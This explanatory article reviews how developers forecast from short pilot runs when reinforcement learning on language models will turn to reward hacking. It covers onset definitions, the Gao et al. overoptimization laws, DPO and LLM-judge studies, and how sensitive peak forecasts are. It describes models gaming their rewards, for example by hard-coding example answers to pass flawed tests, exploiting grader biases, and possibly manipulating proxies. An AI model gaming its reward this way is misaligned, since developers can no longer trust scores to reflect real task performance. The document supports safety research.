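# Predicting from short training runs when a model will start to exploit its reward

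## What does it mean to predict when a training run will start to exploit its reward?

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical score, or reward, for each try, and changes so as to earn more. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, but the scores it uses are imperfect. They may come from a program that runs a handful of tests, or from a second model that imitates human judgments. A training run may improve the model for hundreds of steps, after which its answers get worse while the score keeps climbing. Developers would like to use a short or small run to predict when this will happen in a long one.

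### One step of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and researchers call this assignment its policy. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, each step begins with the model writing a group of answers, or rollouts, to each of several prompts. A scoring program gives every answer a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with its group's average and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) writes this comparison as A_i = R_i − R̄_group, where R_i is the reward for answer i and R̄_group is the group's average. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) train small models to write code with 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, so each step usually uses 256 answers.

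Suppose that one of sixteen answers to a prompt scores 1 and the rest score 0. The mean score is 1/16, so the successful answer gets a signal of +15/16. The update then makes similar answers more likely, regardless of how that answer got its score.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is the measure that stands for the true objective in an experiment, and training does not use it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the objective. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement-learning runs, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that the gap arises because developers can describe what they want in human terms but can only reward something simple enough to measure.

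Suppose a programming exercise shows two worked examples in its prompt, and its scoring program mistakenly checks only those two. A model can earn full marks by solving the problem, or by writing a program that recognizes the two example inputs, returns their stored answers, and returns zero for everything else. The second program is an exploit, and it would fail a larger set of hidden tests, which supplies the gold reward here. Deng and colleagues built a training environment with this weakness. Hard-coded answers were rare at the start but came to dominate training.

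Other failures have no such clear starting point. Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimize a proxy, leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, applies it to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Gold reward varies erratically on a single riddle (the best of 30,000, about potholes, scored 0.55), but the average over many prompts is smooth. As optimization increases, average gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization is the regime past the peak, and Gao and colleagues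 fitted formulas to the whole curve.

### Why nobody simply watches for the turn

A developer who could measure gold reward at every step could keep the checkpoint where it peaked, but gold reward is usually too expensive to measure that often. Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to collect as many human labels as they needed, so they used a large reward model instead. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, define gold reward as unavailable during training. The difficulty is worse when a language model grades open-ended writing against a list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rising score in such runs may reflect better answers or better exploitation of the grader, and that the problem often becomes visible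 only after training has derailed.

Completing a training run to see when the model starts to exploit its reward takes a lot of computing time. Deng and colleagues needed about 49 A100 GPU-hours for one run of a 4-billion-parameter model and about 9,000 for their full collection of 325 runs, and commercial models are far larger. A run that goes wrong can also leave a worse model than the one it started from. Wang and colleagues deliberately biased a grader to give a bonus to answers that praised themselves. Their initial model scored 31.7 on a separate test of instruction following. Training with a grader without this bias raised the score to 33.3, while training with the biased grader lowered it to 23.7.

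A pilot run is a training run that is cut short or made smaller to learn what a full run would do. It shares some or all of the full run's training recipe, meaning the initial model, the prompts and their order, and the settings.

### Three definitions of onset

A forecast of when exploitation starts needs a definition of "starts", and researchers use several. Onset can be the step at which the run first samples an exploit, the gold peak, or the step at which the hack rate (the share of sampled answers that earn proxy reward through an exploit) crosses some threshold. The following invented run, which trains a model on programming exercises for 400 steps with 256 answers a step, shows how far apart these can be.

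| Event in the invented run | Step |
|---|---|
| First exploit among the sampled answers | 90 |
| Gold reward at its highest | 220 |
| Hack rate passes 5% | 240 |
| Hack rate passes one half | 265 |

The model writes 22,784 answers in the first 89 steps, and none is an exploit. At step 90 one answer hard-codes the examples. Exploits then appear occasionally for more than a hundred steps while the model gets better at honest programming. By step 220 only about one answer in 200 is an exploit, but honest improvement has nearly stopped, and exploits now displace correct solutions faster than new correct solutions appear, so gold reward starts to fall. The rise in exploits from there tends to be abrupt. Twenty steps later, 13 of the 256 answers in a batch are exploits, and 25 steps after that, half are.

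One forecaster could name step 90 and another step 265, and both would be right by their own definitions. The first sampled exploit gives the longest warning. A developer who notices it at step 90 has 175 steps to repair the scoring program before exploits make up half the output. But its timing depends on luck and sample size (sampling four times as many answers per step would, on average, find it in roughly a quarter of the steps), and somebody has to recognize it. The gold peak marks the model the developer would want to keep, and finding it requires a measurement that real runs lack. A hack-rate threshold is the easiest to apply once a detector for the exploit exists, but it comes late. A developer who stops the invented run when half the answers are exploits has trained 45 steps past the best model.

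The same disagreement shows up in real runs. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known loopholes. The pass rate on the complete hidden tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. They define onset as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checks, which the run did not reach until about step 164. Between those steps, the model wrote more and more programs that passed the flawed tests and only some of the hidden ones. Such programs lower gold reward but don't count as hacks, which partly explains the 64-step gap. Deng and colleagues use a similarly strict definition in the environment with visible examples, where a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the other tests.

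The measured onset also depends on the chosen thresholds. Wang and colleagues required two signals to rise together, the gap between biased and clean reward and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut, and computed the onset for 12 pairs of thresholds. In four of their six hacked runs, the 12 onsets span at most 14 steps. In the run with a grader that favored a particular output format, they span steps 301 to 443 because the exploit spread slowly. The choice of threshold hardly matters unless the exploit spreads gradually. Low thresholds are also sensitive to noise. At a true hack rate of 5%, a single batch of 256 answers can easily show anything from 2% to 8%, which is presumably why Beigi and colleagues ask for two checks in a row.

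Even with the definition fixed, two runs of the same recipe can reach onset at different steps, because sampling is random. Deng and colleagues therefore forecast a distribution of onset steps. They define onset as the step where the hack rate reaches one half, and look at the distribution's median and its 20th percentile, the step that four in five runs pass without reaching onset.

### What a forecast from a pilot run needs

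A forecast extrapolates a pilot run's measurements past the point where the run stopped. The forecaster has to choose the horizontal axis for this extrapolation.

Steps are the natural unit for the prediction because developers budget in steps, but a step doesn't always change the model by the same amount. Deng and colleagues started from one initial model and got markedly different onsets by changing the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the number of answers per prompt or the order of the prompts. If a pilot differs from the full run in any of these, its steps are not equivalent to the full run's.

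Gao and colleagues instead measured how far the model had moved from where it started. Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy π from the initial policy π_init, or KL distance for short:

KL = average over answers y drawn from π of ln( π(y) / π_init(y) ).

KL distance is measured in nats. At 1 nat, an answer from the trained model is typically e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under that model as under the initial one, and at 6 nats it is about 400 times as probable. Because KL distance behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. In their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the step count, so a pilot at 1 nat after 50 steps would reach about 16 nats at step 200. This rule converts a forecast in nats into a forecast in steps. With a strong enough penalty, KL distance levels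 off, and a run may never reach the distance at which gold reward would have peaked.

For best-of-n, the KL distance depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL distance of about 6 nats from the initial policy, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. They also caution that a tiny but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior a lot while adding little KL distance, which is directly relevant to exploits.

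The remaining candidate for the axis is proxy reward itself. In Gao and colleagues' data, best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, but they never found a satisfactory formula for how it grows. Also, when the proxy is the fraction of tests passed, it cannot exceed 1, so a model that already passes nearly all the tests honestly could switch to exploits while its proxy reward barely changes.

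A forecast also needs a functional form, the family of curves that the forecaster assumes the measurements follow. The pilot's measurements only determine which curve in the family to use, so beyond the pilot's last point the forecast depends on that assumption. Gao and colleagues tried a variant of their reinforcement-learning formula that behaved more sensibly at the very start of training, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

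Last, the data have to constrain the curve. If gold reward has only climbed in a nearly straight line, many curves with widely separated peaks fit it about equally well. A pilot with no exploits constrains the hack rate curve even less. An 80-step pilot of the invented run would contain 20,480 answers and no exploits. We could then say with 95% confidence that the average hack rate during the pilot was below about 0.015%, but we couldn't estimate its growth rate.

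### A pilot that ends clean

Statisticians call a pilot run that stops before onset a censored observation. The term comes from studies of survival, where a patient still alive when a trial closes is known only to have survived longer than the trial. Likewise, if a training run stops at step T before onset, we learn only that onset comes after T.

Prime Intellect researchers secretly rewarded a small model for using one arbitrary word in its stories and counted the steps until half the stories contained it. For "Tuesday", which the untrained model used in 0.16% of stories (its baseline rate), they recorded "> 100" because the run ended at step 100 with the word in 47.7% of stories. A run that ended with the word in no stories would get the same entry, so it helps to record the last hack rate beside the limit. Two of Wang and colleagues' eight combinations of dataset and bias never produced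 hacking. They suspect that the model might have needed many more steps, but the runs alone can't show whether hacking would have started later or not at all.

The estimated onset depends on how one handles clean runs, which end without reaching onset. Suppose that five 300-step runs of a recipe reach onset at steps 250, 265 and 280 and twice not at all. Dropping the clean runs gives a mean onset of 265. Entering them as 300, as Deng and colleagues do for runs that never reach the threshold, gives 279. Both means are too early, because the clean runs' onsets would come after step 300. The median is 280 whatever those later onsets are, which is a good reason to forecast medians. But when more than half of the runs are clean, the median becomes the length of the run, and a simulation that also stays clean scores as a perfect forecast of an onset that nobody observed. The standard remedy is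 to fit a distribution of onsets in which each clean run contributes the probability that onset exceeds the run length T.

Whether a run is censored also depends on how onset is defined. A pilot of the invented run that stops at step 230 has already sampled its first exploit and, if someone measured gold reward, has just passed the gold peak. But if onset is defined as a hack rate of 5%, the pilot is censored because it stopped before reaching that rate.

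## What relation between proxy reward, gold reward and KL distance has been measured?

Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against reward models of many sizes and recorded how gold reward changed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Later studies have reused their formulas for gold reward.

### A reward model in place of human judges

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict those choices, and the policy then trains on its scores. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers from the policy, and they recorded the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used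 the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies imitated the larger model imperfectly, and the researchers could score any answer with both.

The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. It was optimized against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update close to the previous model. The usual KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its initial version, was switched off except in one separate experiment. Scores were shifted so that the initial policy averages zero, and gold reward was scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

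### The two fitted laws

With d as the square root of KL distance, the formulas that Gao and colleagues settled on are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is gold reward, and α and β are constants that differ between proxies. Dividing both sides by d gives R/d, the average gold reward gained per unit of distance. Under best-of-n, this average starts at α and falls by β for each further unit. Under reinforcement learning, it falls by β each time the distance grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the decline slows as distance grows. In both laws, α measures how much the optimization helps and β measures how quickly that benefit wears off.

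In the best-of-n law, α is the slope of the curve at d = 0, whereas in the reinforcement-learning law it is the gold reward at d = 1, since ln 1 = 0. The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails there.

They chose both formulas by trial and error. For reinforcement learning, they also tried d(α − βd^γ), which becomes the best-of-n law when γ = 1. It fit best with small values of γ, where it is almost the same as the logarithmic formula, so they kept the logarithmic one, which has fewer constants. They settled on the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they later collected data up to n = 60,000.

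Independent random noise in the proxy reward can lower α, but it can't make gold reward peak and then fall if both the noise and gold reward are normally distributed. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then raises gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a third of the variance of gold reward, three quarters of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. That share never changes, so gold reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy.

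Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to a different effect. As the policy changes, its answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers won in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

### Where gold reward peaks

Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d, which has slope α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives ln d* = α/β − 1, or d* = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting d* into each formula gives the peak gold reward.

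| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d* at the gold peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL distance at the gold peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which gold reward is back to zero | 2d* | e·d* ≈ 2.7d* |

In one caption, Gao and colleagues give α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n gold score. That is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The maximum score is α²/(4β), which is α/2 times the caption's value, so with α = 1 the caption's value is twice the correct score.

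These two examples use invented constants to illustrate the sizes involved. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, or 7.4 nats.

The position and height of the peak determine the whole curve under either law. If x is distance divided by the peak distance d*, gold reward as a fraction of its peak is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning. At half the peak distance, the formulas give 75% and 85% of the maximum. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning retains 61% of the maximum.

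### What moves the peak

The size of the reward model had the clearest effect. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The KL distance at the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20.

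The proxies share the same α, so if we take the law literally, gold reward at 1 nat equals α whatever the quality of the proxy. The curves for good and bad proxies cross at that point and differ there only in slope, which is α − β. A developer who stopped a pilot at 1 nat and looked only at the level of gold reward could not tell whether further training on the proxy would soon lower gold reward or keep raising it for much longer.

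Proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result, while training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found a regular relation between the number of comparisons and peak gold reward, rather than a rule for α and β.

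Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This is surprising, since a more capable model might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy also covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, so it would reach its peak at a later step. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are thin evidence for a general rule.

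Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that gold reward depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, as stopping early would have done. It raised proxy reward at a given KL distance but not gold reward, which widened the gap between them. If this holds generally, a forecaster can use a pilot run with one penalty to predict a full run with another, provided that both are plotted against KL distance. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's built-in restraint on each update also slows the growth of KL distance, and for reasons they could not explain, it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

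Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated what their law implies if developers do this k times, with each stage covering an equal share of the distance. If α and β stay the same and the stage distances add up, gold reward becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k). Its peak is k times as far out and k times as high as without retraining, as if developers ran k short optimizations in a row and stopped each at its own peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k, because each stage would then be too short for the law to apply.

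### Proxy reward and the limits of the laws

Proxy reward is the one curve every developer already has from training. Gao and colleagues fitted the same two formulas to it. The fits gave much smaller values of β than for gold reward and systematically underestimated proxy reward at larger KL distances. A straight line in d also failed for best-of-n, because the measured curve bends slightly. In the long run, proxy reward seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, but not regularly enough for good extrapolation. A developer therefore can't use these results to find the gold reward peak from proxy reward alone, and also needs either some measurements of gold reward or values of α and β from comparable runs.

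The laws also come from one kind of task and one family of models. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may resemble each other more than a reward model's errors resemble a person's. The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, since the gold model's score is correct by definition.

A more serious worry is adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues, who took the term from an earlier classification, thought their models were too weak to do this but that stronger ones might. They expected such manipulation could come with abrupt changes that break the trends, and they advised caution in extrapolating from the laws.

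### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that these methods also overoptimize.

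"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The models were trained with DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. The gold reward was a win rate, the share of test posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. In many runs the best model appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data.

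Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning law to these win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL distance. A quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. Their data therefore support using d as the horizontal axis much more strongly than they support the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning law. This is a problem for forecasting, because the two laws can agree closely over the measured range and still give different predictions beyond it. Both laws also eventually fall without limit, while a win rate can't drop below zero, so neither can describe these runs very far past the peak.

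Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved to much larger KL distances and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and, with IPO, showed little or no decline. This need not contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters. In direct methods the policy is also the reward model, because the change in an answer's log-probability serves as an implicit reward. Making the policy larger therefore also improves the reward model, which Gao and colleagues had found to matter a great deal.

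Rafailov and colleagues argue that a policy can overoptimize even when training never shows it a new answer, because very different policies can fit the training comparisons equally well. Suppose that a model initially gives three answers equal probability, and that the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally probable. Giving each 50% achieves this, but so does giving each 1% and the remaining 98% to the third answer, which appears in neither comparison. In a small artificial problem, they found that all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data.

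Training loss and the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs of answers are easy to measure, but neither was closely related to win rate for DPO or SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as a judge, which either picks the better of two answers or checks one answer against a list of criteria. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) closely followed the original design, using judges that compare two answers. They trained a gold judge of 32 billion parameters on readers' votes for short stories on Reddit, used its verdicts to train proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained story-writing policies against the proxies. They trained the policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy writes new pairs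 of stories at every step and the proxy judge picks the winner. They measured quality in Elo points, which are computed from pairwise contests, with a 400-point lead meaning 10 to 1 odds of winning.

Some runs showed clear overoptimization. In one, the policy and the proxy judge had 4 billion parameters each, and the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict. Gold Elo peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while proxy Elo rose from 1,808 to 1,972. On the fitted scale, a drop of that size means that the gold judge would prefer the step-320 model's story to the step-460 model's about 85% of the time. The ratings are noisy, though (gold Elo was 577 only ten steps before the end of the run), so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

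Two results from Raychev and colleagues don't fit the earlier findings well. The first is that larger policies tended to peak earlier. Under judges that reasoned first, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that their two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance, but Raychev and colleagues compared peaks by step. KL distance may simply have grown faster for the larger policies, although in the 2022 experiments it grew more slowly for the larger policy.

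A forecaster can't safely use a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set as a substitute for β. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. In newer experiments, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out comparisons than judges that answered at once, but the policies they trained had lower gold peaks in seven of eight matched pairs of runs. Those policies also lost an average of 130 Elo between peak and end, compared with 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge went through different training, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

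As expected, larger judges went with higher Elo scores. In a formula that Raychev and colleagues fitted to 16 configurations, each doubling of the judge's size went with 136 more Elo points for judges that answered at once and 116 for those that reasoned first. They describe the formula as a summary of their data and don't claim that it predicts new runs. They also fitted gold reward against KL distance, but didn't use those fits as evidence because an earlier analysis had smoothed some of the KL values and they couldn't reconstruct all the processing. Their work therefore supports the finding that gold reward rises and then falls when the proxy reward comes from a judge, but it leaves both formulas relating gold reward to KL distance untested in that setting.

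Judges that check criteria give the same general shape. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with GRPO on medical and science questions, where the reward was the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that a cheap judge marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps they gave the policy questions from a different dataset and had both the cheap judge and a stronger one grade the answers. In the medical run with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. Here are the gold scores, in percent, for three policy sizes:

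| Policy size | Medical, best score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

Larger policies reached higher peaks, but the drop after the peak was largest for the middle size in both subjects. This pattern is closer to what Gao and colleagues reported than to the early peak of the large story-writing policy.

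A rubric score, like the share of tests passed, has a maximum, unlike the proxy reward from the learned reward models. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, reward on the training questions averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600. A proxy that close to its maximum can't keep growing in proportion to d, as the learned reward models' scores roughly did.

In all the judge-based experiments, the gold reward comes from another model, and a different gold judge could put the peak elsewhere. The gold judge that Raychev and colleagues trained agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, which does not show that it judges heavily optimized stories equally well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter standard that counts a criterion as satisfied only if three leading models from different families all agree. Each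 of the three agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy, leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single criterion always counted. On the science questions, the three runs with 8 billion parameters all peaked near step 200, with scores between 67.5% and 69.8%. By step 600 the ordinary run had lost 21.5 points, and the runs with missing criteria had lost 18.0 and 16.4. Under either of the fitted laws, runs with the same peak distance and the same gain at the peak must also decline in the same way as d grows. So dropping criteria may have slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, or it may have changed the curve in a way that two constants cannot describe. Plotting the scores against KL distance, rather than training steps, could separate these explanations.

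## How precisely can a fit made before the gold peak locate that peak?

Two constants determine the position of the gold peak in either fitted law, and a pilot run can estimate both while gold reward is still rising. The predicted peak is useful only if the law still holds beyond the pilot's last measurement and small errors in the constants don't move the prediction far.

### What the extrapolation tests covered

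The best-of-n formula was a true advance prediction, as Gao and colleagues say, because they chose it before collecting any data beyond about 6 nats and it still fit at about 10. But in units of d, the prediction extended only from 2.4 to 3.2, 30% past the data they started from.

Their reinforcement-learning test is weaker evidence. They fitted α and β to the data on the left of a cut-off and compared the resulting curves with the measurements on the right. But they had chosen the logarithmic formula by experimenting with all their curves, and had rejected an alternative partly because it extrapolated worse, so the formula would naturally do well when tested on those same curves.

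Gao and colleagues don't say whether any cut-off lay before the gold peak. Their proxies peaked at very different distances, so the same cut-off could come before one curve's peak and after another's. If a cut-off comes after the peak, the test only shows that the formula can continue a decline already in the data, which is much easier than predicting the decline from a rising curve. Their results therefore support the laws as descriptions, and modest extrapolation for best-of-n, but don't establish that a fit made before the peak can locate it.

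The same formulas underestimate proxy reward at larger KL distances, so a forecaster who used them to predict the gap between proxy and gold reward would underestimate the gap too.

### How a small error in β moves the peak

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose gold reward follows the reinforcement-learning law, d(α − β ln d), with α = 0.5 and β = 0.20, and the pilot stops at 4 nats. The table shows what happens if β is 10% lower or higher.

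| β | Gold reward at 4 nats | KL distance at the gold peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.750 | 35 nats | 1.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.723 | 20 nats | 0.90 |
| 0.22 | 0.695 | 13 nats | 0.79 |

Where the pilot ends, the two outer curves are about 0.055 apart and each is within 0.03 of the middle one, on a scale where individual answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. Yet one outer curve peaks at nearly three times the KL distance of the other.

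Under the reinforcement-learning law, the average gain per unit of distance, R/d, falls along a straight line when plotted against ln d, and gold reward peaks where R/d has dropped from α to β. Tilting the line slightly shifts the peak by a modest amount in ln d, and converting back to d turns that shift into a multiplying factor. Under the best-of-n law, R/d falls along a straight line in d itself and gold reward peaks where R/d has dropped to α/2, so a shift in the peak is not turned into a multiplying factor.

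When the error in β is small, each 1% of error shifts the predicted best-of-n peak by about 2% in KL distance and the predicted reinforcement-learning peak by about 2α/β percent, which is 5% in this example. Underestimating β by 10% puts the predicted best-of-n peak 23% too far out and the reinforcement-learning peak 74% too far out. Better proxies have a larger α/β, so their reinforcement-learning peaks are further away and harder to forecast.

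### How many gold labels the forecast needs

Whether a pilot can estimate β to within 10% depends on how many answers the developer scores with the gold measure. Suppose the curve is the same invented one, with its true peak at 20 nats, and the developer scores 1,000 answers at 1 nat and another 1,000 at the end of the pilot. If the scores are independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.032. The next table gives the range of peaks within one standard error of the truth, assuming the law is exactly right.

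| End of the pilot | α estimated from the pilot | α already known from earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 7 to 55 nats | 11 to 36 nats |
| 16 nats | 15 to 27 nats | 17 to 23 nats |

A pilot that stops at 4 nats can barely locate the peak. To reduce the standard error of its estimate to 10% of the peak's KL distance, the developer would need about 110,000 gold scores at each of the two distances. Borrowing α from earlier runs helps a lot, and it might be realistic, since Gao and colleagues could use one α for all their reinforcement-learning proxies. But they showed this for only one policy size, task and gold model, and a slightly wrong α would bias the forecast without widening its calculated range.

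A forecast can be badly wrong about where the peak is and still be a decent guide to when to stop, because under the law gold reward is nearly flat around its peak. If the true peak is at 20 nats, stopping at 35 keeps about 95% of the peak gold reward, and stopping at 13 keeps about 98%. This only works if gold reward declines as gently as the law describes. In the coding run that Beigi and colleagues trained against flawed tests, the hidden-test pass rate eventually fell by three quarters from its peak.

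### Formulas that agree on the pilot and disagree about the peak

Even perfect measurements wouldn't locate the peak precisely if the formula is in doubt. Suppose the pilot measures gold reward with no error and gets 0.500 at 1 nat and 0.723 at 4 nats. Gao and colleagues tried all three formulas below, and each can fit both measurements exactly.

| Formula for gold reward | KL distance at the gold peak | Gold reward at the peak |
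|---|---|---|
| d(α − β ln d) | 20 nats | 0.90 |
| d(α − β ln(1 + d)) | 9.4 nats | 0.79 |
| d(α − βd) | 5.3 nats | 0.74 |

Between 1 and 4 nats, the three curves are never more than 0.02 apart, but the locations of their peaks differ by a factor of almost four. That is a larger difference than the 10% errors in β produced. If the first formula is true and the developer uses the third, the developer stops training at 5.3 nats and loses about 14% of the available gold reward.

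For reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, the evidence favors the first formula, since Gao and colleagues found that the second extrapolated substantially worse. For direct preference optimization, the data from Rafailov and colleagues barely separate the first formula from the third, so a pilot could leave a forecaster with little basis for choosing between estimates of 5 and 20 nats for the peak.

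*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for assuming a single peak. It gives conditions under which gold reward has at most one turning point, whether plotted against the strength of best-of-n selection or against KL distance. If gold reward has risen and then clearly fallen under those conditions, it won't recover. The turning point can also be a minimum, so gold reward that falls from the start of a pilot might later rise. The result applies to methods that select among answers without changing the model's weights.

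### From KL distance to steps

Suppose KL distance in the invented example grows with the square of the step count, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty. If the pilot reaches 4 nats at step 100, the run reaches the 20-nat peak at step 224. The peak moves to step 179 if β is 0.22 and to step 296 if β is 0.18. The uncertainty looks proportionally smaller in steps than in nats because KL distance quadruples when the step count doubles.

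We would expect KL distance to grow with the square of the number of steps if successive updates keep pushing the policy in the same direction, because the distances then add up. If the updates pushed in unrelated directions, the squared distances would add up instead, and KL distance would grow in proportion to steps. The peak would then come at step 502 rather than 224. With an exponent of 1.5, halfway between the two, it would come at step 293. A pilot run can estimate the exponent without gold labels, but the growth may change after the pilot ends.

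*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares runs that penalize distance from the initial model with maximum-entropy runs, which instead reward the policy for staying random. Well-tuned runs with the distance penalty moved away from the initial model quickly at first and then slowly. In the maximum-entropy runs, KL distance grew roughly linearly for models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. The distance between successive versions of the policy also kept increasing, even in runs that looked healthy early on and despite much lower learning rates. A forecaster who assumed that such a policy would keep moving at its early pace would place the peak too late.

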